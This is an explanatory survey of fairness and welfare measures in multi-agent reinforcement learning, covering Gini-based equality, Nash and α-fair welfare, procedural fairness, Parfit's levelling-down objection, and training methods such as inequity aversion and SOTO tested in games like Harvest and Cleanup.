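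In one of their examples, patients 1 and 2 can exchange donors, or patients 2, 3 and 4 can, but the two exchanges can't both happen because each needs patient 2. If the lottery picks the second exchange with probability x, the four patients' chances of a transplant are (1 − x, 1, x, x), and the expected number of transplants is 2 + x.

Utilitarian welfare is highest at x = 1, where patient 1 never gets a kidney. Leximin and E are both highest at x = 1/2, and Nash welfare is highest at x = 2/3. Chang and colleagues don't consider the product of the total and E, but the formula above gives 2 + x/4 for x between 1/2 and 1, so the product is also highest at x = 1. With the corrected Gini coefficient, the product is 2 for every x in that range, so it gives no reason to prefer a lottery that includes patient 1 over one that doesn't.

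The conflict arises because the exchanges differ in size. Chang and colleagues show that a single lottery is best by all of these criteria if every acceptable exchange treats the same number of patients and the exchanges meet a further condition on how they fit together.

The functions in this example apply to each patient's chances, not to what happens after the draw. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise defines maximin, generalized Gini and Nash welfare on agents' expected returns. But *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates welfare for each outcome and then averages the results. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this approach can't guarantee fairness.

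Computing welfare from expected returns can give a very different result from averaging welfare over outcomes. If (100, 0) and (0, 100) are equally likely, maximin welfare is 50 by the first method and 0 by the second. Using expected returns guarantees fairness only if equal chances are enough, and Diamond's coin flip raises the same question of whether they are.

### Where the functions part

Siddique and colleagues require a fair welfare function to have three properties. Efficiency means that the score rises when one agent gains and no other agent loses. Impartiality is another name for anonymity. Equity is a strict form of the transfer principle, in which every equalizing transfer must raise the score.

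All the functions here are impartial, but they differ on the other two properties and on separability. A function is separable if an agent whose return is the same in two outcomes doesn't affect how the function ranks those outcomes.

| Measure | Efficiency | Equity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| E alone | no | yes | no |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | yes |
| Mean × E | yes | yes | no |
| Mean × corrected E | except for gains to the richest agent | yes | no |
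| Maximin | only for gains to the poorest agent | only for transfers to the poorest agent | no |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash | if all returns are positive | if all returns are positive | if all returns are positive |
| α-fair, 0 < α < 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The first row assumes a positive total. The entries for maximin assume that one agent is poorer than all the others, because if two agents tie for poorest, helping only one of them doesn't raise the minimum.

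E fails efficiency because E falls when the richest agent gains. Multiplying by the total fixes this, which is the main argument for the product. Utilitarian welfare fails equity because a transfer doesn't change the total. Leximin satisfies all three properties, but it allows no trade-off between the poorest agent and the rest, so it ranks (11, 11, 11, 11) above (10, 1000, 1000, 1000).

The product of total return and E is not separable, so its ranking of two outcomes can depend on the return of an agent who gets the same amount in both. Suppose a new rule changes two agents' returns from 10 and 20 to 11 and 18, and a third agent's return stays the same. If the third agent has 0, the rule raises the product from 16.7 to 17. If the third agent has 100, the rule lowers it from 70 to 69.7.

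This happens because the weights depend on rank. When the third agent is the poorest, the one-point gain has a weight of 1 and the two-point loss has a weight of 0.33, so the gain counts for more. When the third agent is the richest, the weights are 1.67 and 1, and the loss counts for more. Someone who thinks that agents' relative positions matter may accept this. But it also means that whether the rule counts as an improvement can depend on the return of an agent it doesn't affect.

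### Comparing one agent's rewards with another's

A welfare function also makes assumptions about whether a point of reward means the same for different agents. One way to find these assumptions is to measure the rewards differently and see whether the ranking of outcomes can change.

| Function | Same bonus for every agent | A different bonus for each agent | All returns doubled | One agent's returns doubled |
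|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | same ranking | same ranking | same ranking | can change |
| Mean × E | same ranking | can change | same ranking | can change |
| Maximin and leximin | same ranking | can change | same ranking | can change |
| Nash | can change | can change | same ranking | same ranking |
| α-fair, α other than 0 or 1 | can change | can change | same ranking | can change |

Utilitarian welfare assumes that a one-point gain is worth the same to every agent, but it doesn't require knowing who is better off. Maximin and leximin require knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. The product requires both equally valuable gains and knowledge of who is worse off, because it ranks the agents and then adds up their returns.

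Giving each agent 25 extra points raises the product of the mean and E by exactly 25, whatever the returns, but it also changes E itself unless all the returns are equal. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* makes the more general point that weighted sums of ranked incomes are compatible both with the view that equal percentage increases leave inequality unchanged and with the view that equal absolute increases do.

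Nash welfare, by contrast, doesn't require agents' points to be comparable, but it does require a meaningful zero point. An apple can be worth 1 point to one agent and 2 to another, because doubling one agent's returns doubles the product of returns for every outcome without changing their ranking. But adding 25 points to each agent's return changes the Nash scores of the three groups from 22.1, 18 and 0 to 48.7, 43 and 56.7. The group with the failed learner moves from last place to first, although no agent behaved differently.

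In Harvest, every agent gets the same reward for an apple, so it is reasonable to compare their returns if apples are what matters. The comparison is harder to justify when agents have different reward functions. If a designer doubles the reward for one type of agent to make it learn faster, that agent's return rises without it getting any more apples, and both the total and the product may now rank outcomes higher when it gets more of the food. Calculating the welfare score from apples instead of training rewards avoids this.

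## When equal returns are not fair returns

Suppose two agents in Harvest each eat 10 apples and earn 1 point per apple. Their returns are (10, 10) and E is 1. If the designer doubles the first agent's reward per apple and both agents behave as before, the returns become (20, 10) and E falls to 0.833. The first agent's incentives are the same, because doubling all its rewards doubles the value of every option and so doesn't change how the options rank.

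With other multipliers, E for the same 20 apples can take any value from 1 down to almost 0.5, the minimum for two agents. In any group where every agent has a positive return, some multipliers make E exactly 1, however few apples the poorest agent ate. E therefore measures how evenly agents share something only if a point represents the same amount of it for every agent.

A reward function determines which outcomes an agent learns to pursue, but not how much those outcomes matter compared with another agent's. Counting apples instead of points avoids the problem of units, but it assumes that an apple matters equally to every agent. Suppose the agents stand for people, and one needs 20 apples to survive while another needs 5. If each gets 12, the equality measure E is 1, but only the second survives.

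The same behaviour can have two very different equality scores, depending on which rewards are counted. In one Cleanup experiment, Wei and colleagues trained two agents on the average of their rewards. Both agents therefore had the same training return, and E calculated from those returns was 1. E was 0.06 when calculated from what each agent earned in the game itself, because one agent ate nearly all the apples.

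### Who did the work

Equal apples can also hide unequal work. If two agents in Cleanup eat 50 apples each, E is 1 even if one of them did all the cleaning. Wei and colleagues therefore apply the corrected equality formula to labour as well:

M = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| / (2(N − 1) Σᵢ Lᵢ).

Lᵢ is the number of steps on which agent i uses the cleaning beam. M is 1 if all agents clean equally often and 0 if one agent does all the cleaning. These are the averages for pairs of agents over ten seeds:

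| What the agents learned from | E | M | Reward per cleaning action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.34 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.06 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Own reward, with a penalty for inequality | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

The third row shows why a separate measure of labour is useful. The penalty for inequality raised E well above its value for selfish agents, but the work was still divided very unevenly. Wei and colleagues conclude that the free rider mostly left more apples for the cleaner and did little to help with the river. The average M of 0.22 also combines different outcomes, since seven of the ten pairs had one cleaner and one free rider, two had two cleaners, and one had none.

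Dividing the work evenly didn't make these groups less productive. The pairs with the highest M also earned the most per cleaning action. That may not hold in larger groups or on maps where walking between the river and the orchard takes longer, since specialists would then save more time.

M has the same limitations as E. If two agents each clean once, M is 1 even though the river stays dirty, so Wei and colleagues also report the total amount of cleaning. M counts every use of the beam, including shots at clean water, but not the time an agent spends walking to the river.

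Even together, E and M don't show whether the agents that work more also eat more. Suppose agent A eats 60 apples and agent B eats 40. If A cleans 60 times and B cleans 40 times, each gets one apple per cleaning action. If A cleans 40 times and B cleans 60 times, B works more but eats less. The corrected E and M are 0.8 in both cases. Listing each agent's apples and cleaning actions side by side would distinguish the two cases and show when an unequal split of the apples is a reasonable return for extra work.

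### Agents with different abilities

The agents in those pairs had the same abilities and earned the same reward per apple. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied what happens when agents differ. They used Harvest with ten agents and a two-player game called Coins, in which each agent has its own colour. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. The variants used these types of agent:

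| Type | Reward per item | Other difference | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | none | both |
| Low-reward | 0.5 | taking the other agent's coin costs that agent 3 | both |
| High-reward | 1.5 | taking the other agent's coin costs that agent 1 | both |
| Wide-zap | 1 | larger time-out beam | Harvest |
| Spawn-biased | 1 | after it takes the other agent's coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps | Coins |

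Each Harvest group had five agents of one type and five of another, and each Coins pair had one of each. Low-reward agents played with high-reward ones, while wide-zap and spawn-biased agents played with standard ones.

If five low-reward and five high-reward agents all eat the same number of apples, the high-reward agents get 75% of the total reward and E is 0.75. To raise E to 1, the low-reward agents would have to eat three times as many apples as the others. An agent that learns to equalize rewards is therefore trying to correct a gap that no agent's behaviour caused.

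Demir and colleagues tested two methods that add such a motive. Both keep a running tally of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The first, inequity aversion, subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when its tally is behind or ahead of the others'. Suppose all the agents eat at the same pace, so the tally is 1 for each low-reward agent and 3 for each high-reward agent. A low-reward agent is then 2 points behind five of its nine companions, so its penalty at each step is 10/9, or about 1.11, multiplied by a weight α. With α = 1, the penalty is more than twice the 0.5 points the agent gets for an apple.

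In Harvest, the low-reward agents with this penalty stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for falling behind. The penalty probably had this effect because it depended mainly on what the other agents ate, so the low-reward agents could do little to reduce it by foraging.

The second method, social value orientation, turns the comparison into an angle:

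θ = arctan(average tally of the others / own tally).

An angle of 45 degrees means an agent is doing as well as the others on average, and the agent loses reward in proportion to how far its angle is from 45. In the example, a low-reward agent's angle is about 65 degrees. It can lower the angle toward 45 by eating more, or by knocking high-reward agents out of the game so that their tallies fall.

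Low-reward agents seem to have learned to target high-reward agents. Demir and colleagues infer this because both types hit others about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time in time-out. The evidence is indirect, because the measures show how often each type hit someone and how often each type was out, but not who hit whom. High-reward agents hitting each other could explain part of the difference in time-out. Still, that difference disappeared when Demir and colleagues changed how the agents compared their rewards.

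The other variants show that an advantage in ability doesn't always lead to a higher return. Among selfish agents in Coins, the spawn-biased agent earned less than its standard partner. Each time it took its partner's coin, more coins of its own colour appeared, and the partner took most of them. In the Harvest variant with wide beams, inequity aversion raised returns and reduced fighting, but also widened the gap between wide-zap and standard agents.

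### Judging each agent by its own range

Demir and colleagues propose comparing how well each agent is doing relative to its own possible rewards. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a previous conviction adds five years to one player's sentence whatever happens. The table gives years in prison as negative rewards, with the player without a conviction first:

| Choices | Original rewards | Rescaled rewards |
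|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (−1, −6) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Only the first player cooperates | (−3, −5) | (0, 1) |
| Only the second player cooperates | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |
| Both defect | (−2, −7) | (0.33, 0.33) |

In the original rewards, the second player's five extra years always leave them worse off than the first player, even when they exploit the first. Rescaling each player's worst result to 0 and best to 1 makes the exploitation visible and removes the extra years from the comparison. The rescaled rewards help detect who is cooperating, but someone who thinks the extra years are unjust would want a fairness measure to include them.

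In the simulations, the agents don't know their possible rewards in advance, so the method uses the lowest and highest tallies that each agent has had so far in the episode:

rescaled tally = (current − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far).

This can make a deprived agent look well off. Tallies start at zero, so if rewards are never negative, the formula reduces to the current tally divided by its highest value so far. An agent therefore scores 1 as soon as it eats its first apple, however long it has gone without food.

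The problem can also arise long after an agent's first apple. Suppose a tally loses 10% of its value at each step. Agent A eats one apple every 20 steps. Agent B used to eat one every step but now eats one every second step. A's tally averages 0.5 and peaks at 1.14, while B's averages 5 and once reached nearly 10. Dividing each tally by its peak gives averages of 0.44 for A and 0.5 for B, so the two look almost equally well off, although B is eating ten times as many apples. Just after eating, A even looks better off than B, so inequity aversion would penalize A for being ahead.

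The formula can't distinguish an agent that earns little because its apples are worth less from one that earns little because others keep it out of the best region. Measuring the range in advance would help, for example by training each type of agent alone on the map and recording its best return. Exclusion by other agents would then lower the score instead of shrinking the range.

Demir and colleagues make two more changes. One multiplies each agent's fairness penalty by a weight, so that agents with more influence on the environment face a stricter standard. The other has each agent compare itself only with agents it can see, which also share their information about the others. With all three changes, low-reward and high-reward agents in Harvest both kept foraging and fought less, and pairs in Coins learned faster to leave each other's coins alone. The main experiments test the changes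 together, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from rescaling.

They justify their approach by analogy with progressive taxation, in which people with higher incomes contribute more. The analogy supports the weights better than the rescaling. A progressive tax requires comparing people's incomes directly, whereas under rescaling, a rich person and a poor person would count as equally well off if each were at the top of their own range.

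### Equal shares or proportional shares

A simpler game shows how far equality can differ from other standards of fairness. In a donation game, each player can accept a loss to give the other a larger gain. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) examines an asymmetric version in which player X gives up 1 point to give player Y 3 points, and Y gives up 1 point to give X 2 points. If both cooperate, X gains 1 point per round and Y gains 2.

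Dimou and McAvoy call an outcome fair if the players' payoffs are in the same proportion as under mutual cooperation, where X earns 1 point per round and Y earns 2. An outcome is equal if both players earn the same. If Y always cooperates, X can equalize the payoffs by cooperating in only three quarters of the rounds, which gives each player 1.25 points per round. Compared with mutual cooperation, X gains 0.25 points per round, Y loses 0.75, and the total falls from 3 to 2.5.

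The 1:2 proportion accounts for what each player gains from cooperation, but not for what each gives. X provides the larger benefit and receives the smaller payoff. Someone who thinks that payoffs should be proportional to the benefits players provide, 3:2 in this case, would want to move in the opposite direction, past equality:

| Standard, if Y always cooperates | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Total | E |
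|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportion as mutual cooperation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Equality | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Proportional to benefits given | 1.36 | 0.91 | 2.27 | 0.90 |

Dimou and McAvoy mainly ask which of these relationships one player can guarantee, whatever the other does. Their formula implies that X can enforce equality if the game lasts at least four rounds on average. When the average is exactly four, X does this by defecting in the first round and then copying Y's previous move. If Y always cooperates, both average 1.25 points per round, and if Y always defects, both get nothing.

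This works because a donation by X changes the gap between them by 4 points, while one by Y changes it by only 3. X therefore needs to return only three donations for every four by Y, which allows for the chance that the game ends before X can reciprocate. To enforce the 1:2 proportion, X has to return every donation, which X can guarantee only in a game that never ends.

Y can't enforce equality. If X cooperates in every round, Y gets a higher return than X even if Y always cooperates too. An equal result in this game may reflect one player's power to impose it rather than an agreement that equality is fair.

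### Fairness without a common unit

Egalitarians disagree about what should be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) lists several possibilities, including that people should get the same, that others should treat them the same, and that others should treat them as equals. E measures only the first of these. Some other concepts of fairness don't involve comparing one agent's points with another's.

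An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent would prefer another's share to its own. It is *proportional* if each of N agents gets at least 1/N of what the whole supply would be worth to it. Suppose two agents divide 10 apples and 10 berries. Agent A values an apple at 3 points and a berry at 1, while agent B values each at 1.

| Division | Returns of A and B | E | Envy-free? | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
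| A gets the apples, B the berries | (30, 10) | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| A gets the berries, B the apples | (10, 10) | 1 | no | no |

In the first division, A prefers its apples and B wouldn't gain by swapping. In the second, the returns are equal, but A would rather have B's apples, and it gets only 10 of the 40 points it would get from all the fruit. Doubling B's rewards would raise E in the first division to 0.9 without changing either agent's preferences, so that division would still be envy-free and proportional.

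These concepts add little when agents want the same thing and value it equally. In Harvest, an agent envies any agent that has more apples, so only an equal division is envy-free. The concepts are more useful in games that have several goods or agents with different tastes.

*Proportional fairness* is a different idea despite the similar name. It usually means maximizing Nash welfare, which doesn't depend on each agent's unit of reward either. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) combines it with altruism in Cleanup. When the agents differed, this produced a lower Gini coefficient and higher efficiency than training for the sum of returns, and it kept agents from settling into specialized, unequal roles. Perfectly maximizing the sum would give the highest possible total return, so any gain in the total must come from how the agents learned.

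*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) also mentions individual fairness, which limits how differently a system may treat similar agents. The difference in treatment can't exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the agents. Someone has to decide which differences are relevant. For example, an agent's skill may justify different treatment, but its starting position may not.

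*Equality of opportunity* raises the same question. The copies of one trained agent that provide a baseline for luck can also show whether a map gives agents equal opportunities. If the copies in some starting positions earn more over many episodes, the positions are unequal. If different agents take turns in every position and still earn different amounts, the remaining gap comes from differences between the agents. E would be below 1 in both cases, but someone who cares only about opportunity would object to the first gap and might accept the second.

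### An equal say in the decision

People also care about how a group makes its decisions. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) describes a woman who left traffic court angry, even though the judge had dismissed her case, because the judge never heard the evidence she had brought.

They study groups that repeatedly choose one of several options, each of which gives every agent some reward. In one of their examples, two children both like the front seat of a car best, then the back right, then the back left. If one child always sits in the back right and the other alternates between the front and the back left, both may be equally satisfied on average. If the seats are worth 3, 2 and 1, each child averages 2 and E is 1, but only the child who alternates ever gets the front seat.

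Caiata and colleagues define procedural fairness as equal control over the choice. Each of N agents controls 1/N of the probability and assigns it to its favourite option or options. Suppose two agents get 1 point from option 1 and nothing from option 2, and a third agent has the opposite rewards. Three policies compare as follows:

| Aim | Probabilities of the options | Expected returns | Total | E | Voice score |
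|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 2/3 and 1/3 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 1.67 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Equal returns | 1/2 and 1/2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Highest total | 1 and 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each agent is given an equal share of the probability, and the voice score is the most probability that can be counted as going from these shares to the agents' favourites. Under equal returns, the first two agents control two thirds of the probability between them, but the favourite they share has only half, so a sixth of the total can't go to it.

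Equal voice guarantees each agent at least 1/N of the highest expected return it could get, so it is proportional in the earlier sense. Equal voice can still conflict with equal returns. Suppose agent 1 gets 0.5 points from its favourite option, agent 2 gets 1 from a different one, and neither gets anything from the other's favourite. Equal voice gives each option a probability of one half, so the returns are 0.25 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. To equalize the returns, the group has to choose agent 1's favourite two thirds of the time. If the agents differ only in their unit of reward, this gives agent 1 more influence for no good reason.

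Caiata and colleagues compared six policies on 7,776 artificial problems with 2 to 10 agents. They also used real rankings of four options by 50 people, and assigned a fixed reward to each rank. Each cell gives the average for the artificial problems first and the result for the real rankings second:

| Policy | Voice | Equality | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
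| Most equal returns | 0.67 / 0.74 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Highest total | 0.78 / 0.38 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.80 |
| Generalized Gini | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.99 |

They conclude that giving agents equal voice reduces equality and total return only slightly, while policies that aim for good outcomes often give agents unequal influence. When agents disagreed more, the voice scores of most outcome-based policies fell, but the voice score of the most equal policy rose.

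The equality column makes the loss of equality look smaller than E would. Its score is one minus the amount by which the average squared gap exceeds its smallest possible value, and because all rewards are between 0 and 1, squaring shrinks the gaps. For the returns (0.25, 0.5), this score is 0.94, while E is 0.83. This helps explain why even the policy with the highest total reward has an equality score of 0.97 on the artificial problems.

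A stronger objection is that equal voice doesn't account for how much agents care about each choice. In another of their examples, agent 1 gets 1 point from option 1 and 0.99 from option 2, while agent 2 gets 0 and 1. Always choosing option 2 gives returns of (0.99, 1). Under equal voice, each option is chosen half the time, so agent 1 gains only 0.005 points and agent 2 loses 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value representation for its own sake. That is easier to defend when the agents represent people who want a say than when they are only programs.

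### Levelling down

Even if everyone agrees on the units and no agent has a special claim, equality may not be worth pursuing for its own sake. Reducing the returns from (10, 20, 30, 40) to (10, 10, 10, 10) raises E from 0.75 to 1, but no agent gains and the total falls from 100 to 40.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1991), the philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this to challenge the view that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who holds that view must say the change is an improvement in at least one respect. They must also say that if some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be better in one respect, even though it would help no one. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

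It applies to what he called telic egalitarians, who think inequality makes an outcome worse whatever caused it. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it is unjust, which usually means someone did wrong in producing it. They could accept a low E caused by where apples happen to grow but object to the same E if one agent had driven the others away.

Demir and colleagues' low-reward agents seem to have attacked high-reward agents to close the gap. If so, they came close to levelling down in practice. This isn't a pure case, because the attacks could also have left them more apples, but the method would have rewarded them for narrowing the gap even if they had gained no food.

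Most egalitarians care about other things besides equality. Total return multiplied by E, for instance, falls from 75 to 40 in the example, so levelling down is worse overall by this measure. Parfit (2012) argues that this doesn't answer the objection, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. He finds it implausible that levelling down is better in any way.

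The corrected Gini coefficient gives the richest agent's return no weight in the product, so levelling down doesn't always lower the product. For example, cutting the top return from 40 to 30 leaves it at 66.7.

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit (1997) introduces it with a case from Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability, and can move either to a city with better treatment for the disabled child or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, even though the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city.

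An egalitarian can explain this by pointing out that the second child is worse off than the first. On the priority view, the second child's claim is strong because that child is badly off, and it would be just as strong if the first child didn't exist. The α-fair welfare functions with positive α fit the priority view because they weight each point of return only by its recipient's own return. Reducing anyone's return lowers the score and improves no part of it. Maximin and leximin never rank a levelled-down outcome higher either.

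Egalitarians have several replies. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues that they can accept the implication. The objection relies on the idea that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, and Temkin rejects this. For example, a world in which wicked people fare better than good ones may be worse in terms of justice, even if changing it would benefit nobody.

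The survey *Prioritarianism* (2014) describes a different reply by Thomas Christiano, who argues that caring about equality in some good only makes sense if more of the good is better than less. Equality at a lower level therefore isn't an improvement, even from a purely egalitarian point of view. E doesn't reflect this version of equality, since it is 1 for both (10, 10, 10, 10) and (40, 40, 40, 40).

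According to the same survey, Ingmar Persson and Campbell Brown argue that the priority view also faces the levelling-down objection. Atkinson's index suggests one way to make that case. At α = 1, the welfare of (10, 20, 30, 40) is equivalent to 22.1 points each. This is the mean, 25, multiplied by one minus the Atkinson index, 0.885. Levelling everyone down to 10 lowers the mean to 10 but raises the second factor to 1, so it seems to improve something here too. A defender of the priority view can answer that this factor only results from how someone chose to divide up the score, and that the view attaches no value to it.

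## What happens when agents are trained for equality

Levelling down becomes a practical risk when agents are trained for equality, because agents rewarded for a higher equality score can learn to raise it by reducing another agent's return. Designers have penalized individual agents for differences between their own returns and others', trained whole groups to maximize a welfare function, and limited or penalized inequality while agents pursue ordinary rewards. These approaches differ in how much total return they give up and in whether they encourage levelling down.

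### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues took their method from economics. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed that many people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. Their model covers games in which each player receives a single payoff. In Harvest and Cleanup, agents eat at different moments, so comparing rewards step by step would show a gap almost every time somebody ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore used the running tally described earlier,

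eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where rᵢ(t) is the agent's reward at step t, and γλ is the fraction of the tally kept from one step to the next. At each step, the agent learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

The α term is a penalty for being behind, which they compare to envy, and the β term is a penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. Every agent has to see every other agent's tally at every step.

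Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt weight, β, has a larger effect than its size suggests because each apple stays in the tally and adds to the penalty for many steps. If a tally loses 5% of its value per step, one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20 points over time. With β = 0.05, an agent ahead of all the others then loses about 1 point in total, as much as the apple was worth.

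Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately in groups of five. In Cleanup, guilt led two of the five agents to consistently clean large amounts of waste, and the total return was much higher than for selfish agents. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty quickly by cleaning, since that grows apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining a free rider doesn't clean the river. The guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

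In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable by fining the agents that ate too fast. The total return rose, but fines cancelled a large part of what the agents gathered.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared, which suggests that the penalties helped mainly as an early warning. An agent that overeats normally faces the consequences only when the apples run out, whereas envy and guilt change its rewards almost at once. The experiments provide less evidence about equality. Hughes and colleagues plot E for Cleanup without stating values, and for Harvest they instead report total return, apples eaten and sustainability.

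In a simpler game, envy has no useful side effect. Two players collect apples in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many. The player on the right has a button that removes all the apples the other player hasn't yet collected. Unlike selfish agents, envious agents pressed the button even though it gained them no apples, which is a pure case of levelling down.

This follows from the formula, which, when applied to the final returns of two players, gives the poorer one 1 + α for earning an extra point and α for destroying one of the other's points. With α = 5, destroying a point is worth five sixths as much as earning one. Guilt doesn't have this effect, because an agent that is ahead widens the gap when it harms the other.

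### Adding altruism

One way to avoid this is to make agents value each other's returns as well as equality. In the method of Wei and colleagues, each of two agents maximizes

uᵢ = (w Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − w) Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight w sets how selfish the agent is. With ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted average of the two returns, and as ρ falls, the lower return counts for more. R covers the rewards from the current step onward, so agents learn from the later effects of an action, not from accumulated past rewards. They still need to know each other's rewards.

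In the two-agent Cleanup experiments described earlier, this method scored higher on E than inequity aversion and also produced a higher total, 0.31 points per step against 0.14. Selfish agents earned 0.12.

Wei and colleagues also varied each parameter separately. Making the agents less selfish increased the amount of cleaning and spread it more evenly, but when w became very small, the apples and the work were divided much less equally. Lowering ρ hardly changed the amount of cleaning but made the agents share the apples and the work more evenly. In Harvest with five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference to performance. Fairness alone may have little effect there because selfish agents can already deplete the apples in nearly equal shares.

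*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses logarithms instead. Each agent maximizes

Jᵢ = log Vᵢ + a × Σⱼ log Vⱼ,

where V is an agent's expected return and the sum covers the other agents. With a = 0, the agent is selfish. With a = 1, all agents maximize the same quantity, the logarithm of Nash welfare.

The paper derives how much altruism makes mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. If T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for being exploited, the level of altruism, a, must be at least log(T/R)/log(R/S). Wu's payoffs include a zero, which has no logarithm. If we add 1 to each payoff, T, R and S become 4, 3 and 1, and the threshold is 0.26, compared with 0.5 without logarithms. If we add 100, the threshold is 0.49, so how much logarithms lower it depends heavily on the constant added.

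The main experiment put seven agents in Cleanup for episodes of 100 steps. Agents that maximized the plain total together ate about 40 apples per episode, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. Only two learned to harvest. If the other five ate nothing, a Gini coefficient of 0.8 means that one agent ate about 80% of the apples. With the logarithmic objective and a = 1, the group ate about 120 apples and shared them much more evenly.

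Training for equality didn't reduce total return here, probably because the plain total is hard to learn from. Each agent receives the rewards of six others, most of which have little to do with its own actions. The logarithmic objective reduces this noise by dividing each agent's contribution by its expected return. The noise still seems to affect full altruism. In a comparison of different weights, a = 0.7 produced the most apples, while a = 1 produced the fewest apples and the highest Gini coefficient. Apples grew quickly relative to the number of agents, so these results may not hold in a game with real scarcity.

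### Maximizing the group's welfare

Two earlier methods, FEN and SOTO, also train agents toward a goal for the whole group. In FEN (Jiang and Lu, 2019), each agent has a controller that switches between a policy for earning its own reward and several policies that explore fairer behaviour. The controller learns from a reward that favours high returns for the group and penalizes unfairness. In SOTO (Zimmer et al., 2021), each agent has one policy trained on its own reward and another trained on a welfare function, such as a generalized Gini or α-fair function.

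Later comparisons show that neither method guarantees its intended result. Nguyen and colleagues tested both in a scheduling game in which four agents share one server. SOTO with generalized Gini welfare kept the server busy 99% of the time, but the coefficient of variation was 1.71. This is close to the maximum of 1.73 for four agents, so one agent had almost exclusive use of the server.

Dong, Li and colleagues tested FEN and SOTO in three resource games in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*. Agents trained with either method collected less in total than agents trained only for their own rewards. Dong and colleagues were later researchers testing existing methods, and different settings might have produced better results. They also object that such methods often require agents to share private information. Real agents may not want to share it, and some may be offline when others need it.

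The most recent of these welfare methods comes with a mathematical guarantee. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train all agents to maximize

J = Σᵢ U(ν + Vᵢ),

where U is the α-fair welfare function for a single agent and ν is a positive constant that keeps its input above zero. (This α is the inequality-aversion parameter of that function, not the weight on envy.) A small gain for an agent counts in proportion to (ν + Vᵢ)^(−α), so poorer agents count for more as α rises.

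The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, each accounting for the updates before it. Xu and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, no round of updates lowers J, and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise J by changing its policy alone. This equilibrium may not be the best outcome for the group, because improving welfare might require two agents to change together, for example by swapping the roles of cleaner and harvester.

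In practice, neural networks approximate these calculations. Xu and colleagues tested two versions, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, which limit the size of each update in different ways. They compared them with the same algorithms trained on the plain total:

| Game | Apples eaten | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | slightly more than with the plain total | lower, and mostly falling as α rose |
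| Cleanup | almost no advantage | mostly falling as α rose |

The exception in Harvest was α-fair HAPPO at α = 1.5, which produced less equal returns than the general pattern would predict. Xu and colleagues think this was probably because it was difficult to tune. In Cleanup, the same version's harvest dropped sharply at times during training.

Large values of α can make learning unstable because they put so little weight on successful agents. At α = 1.5, an agent whose return is 100 times another's gets a thousandth of the other's weight. Training then depends almost entirely on the agent with the lowest return, and if that agent fails to explore, the whole group receives a poor learning signal.

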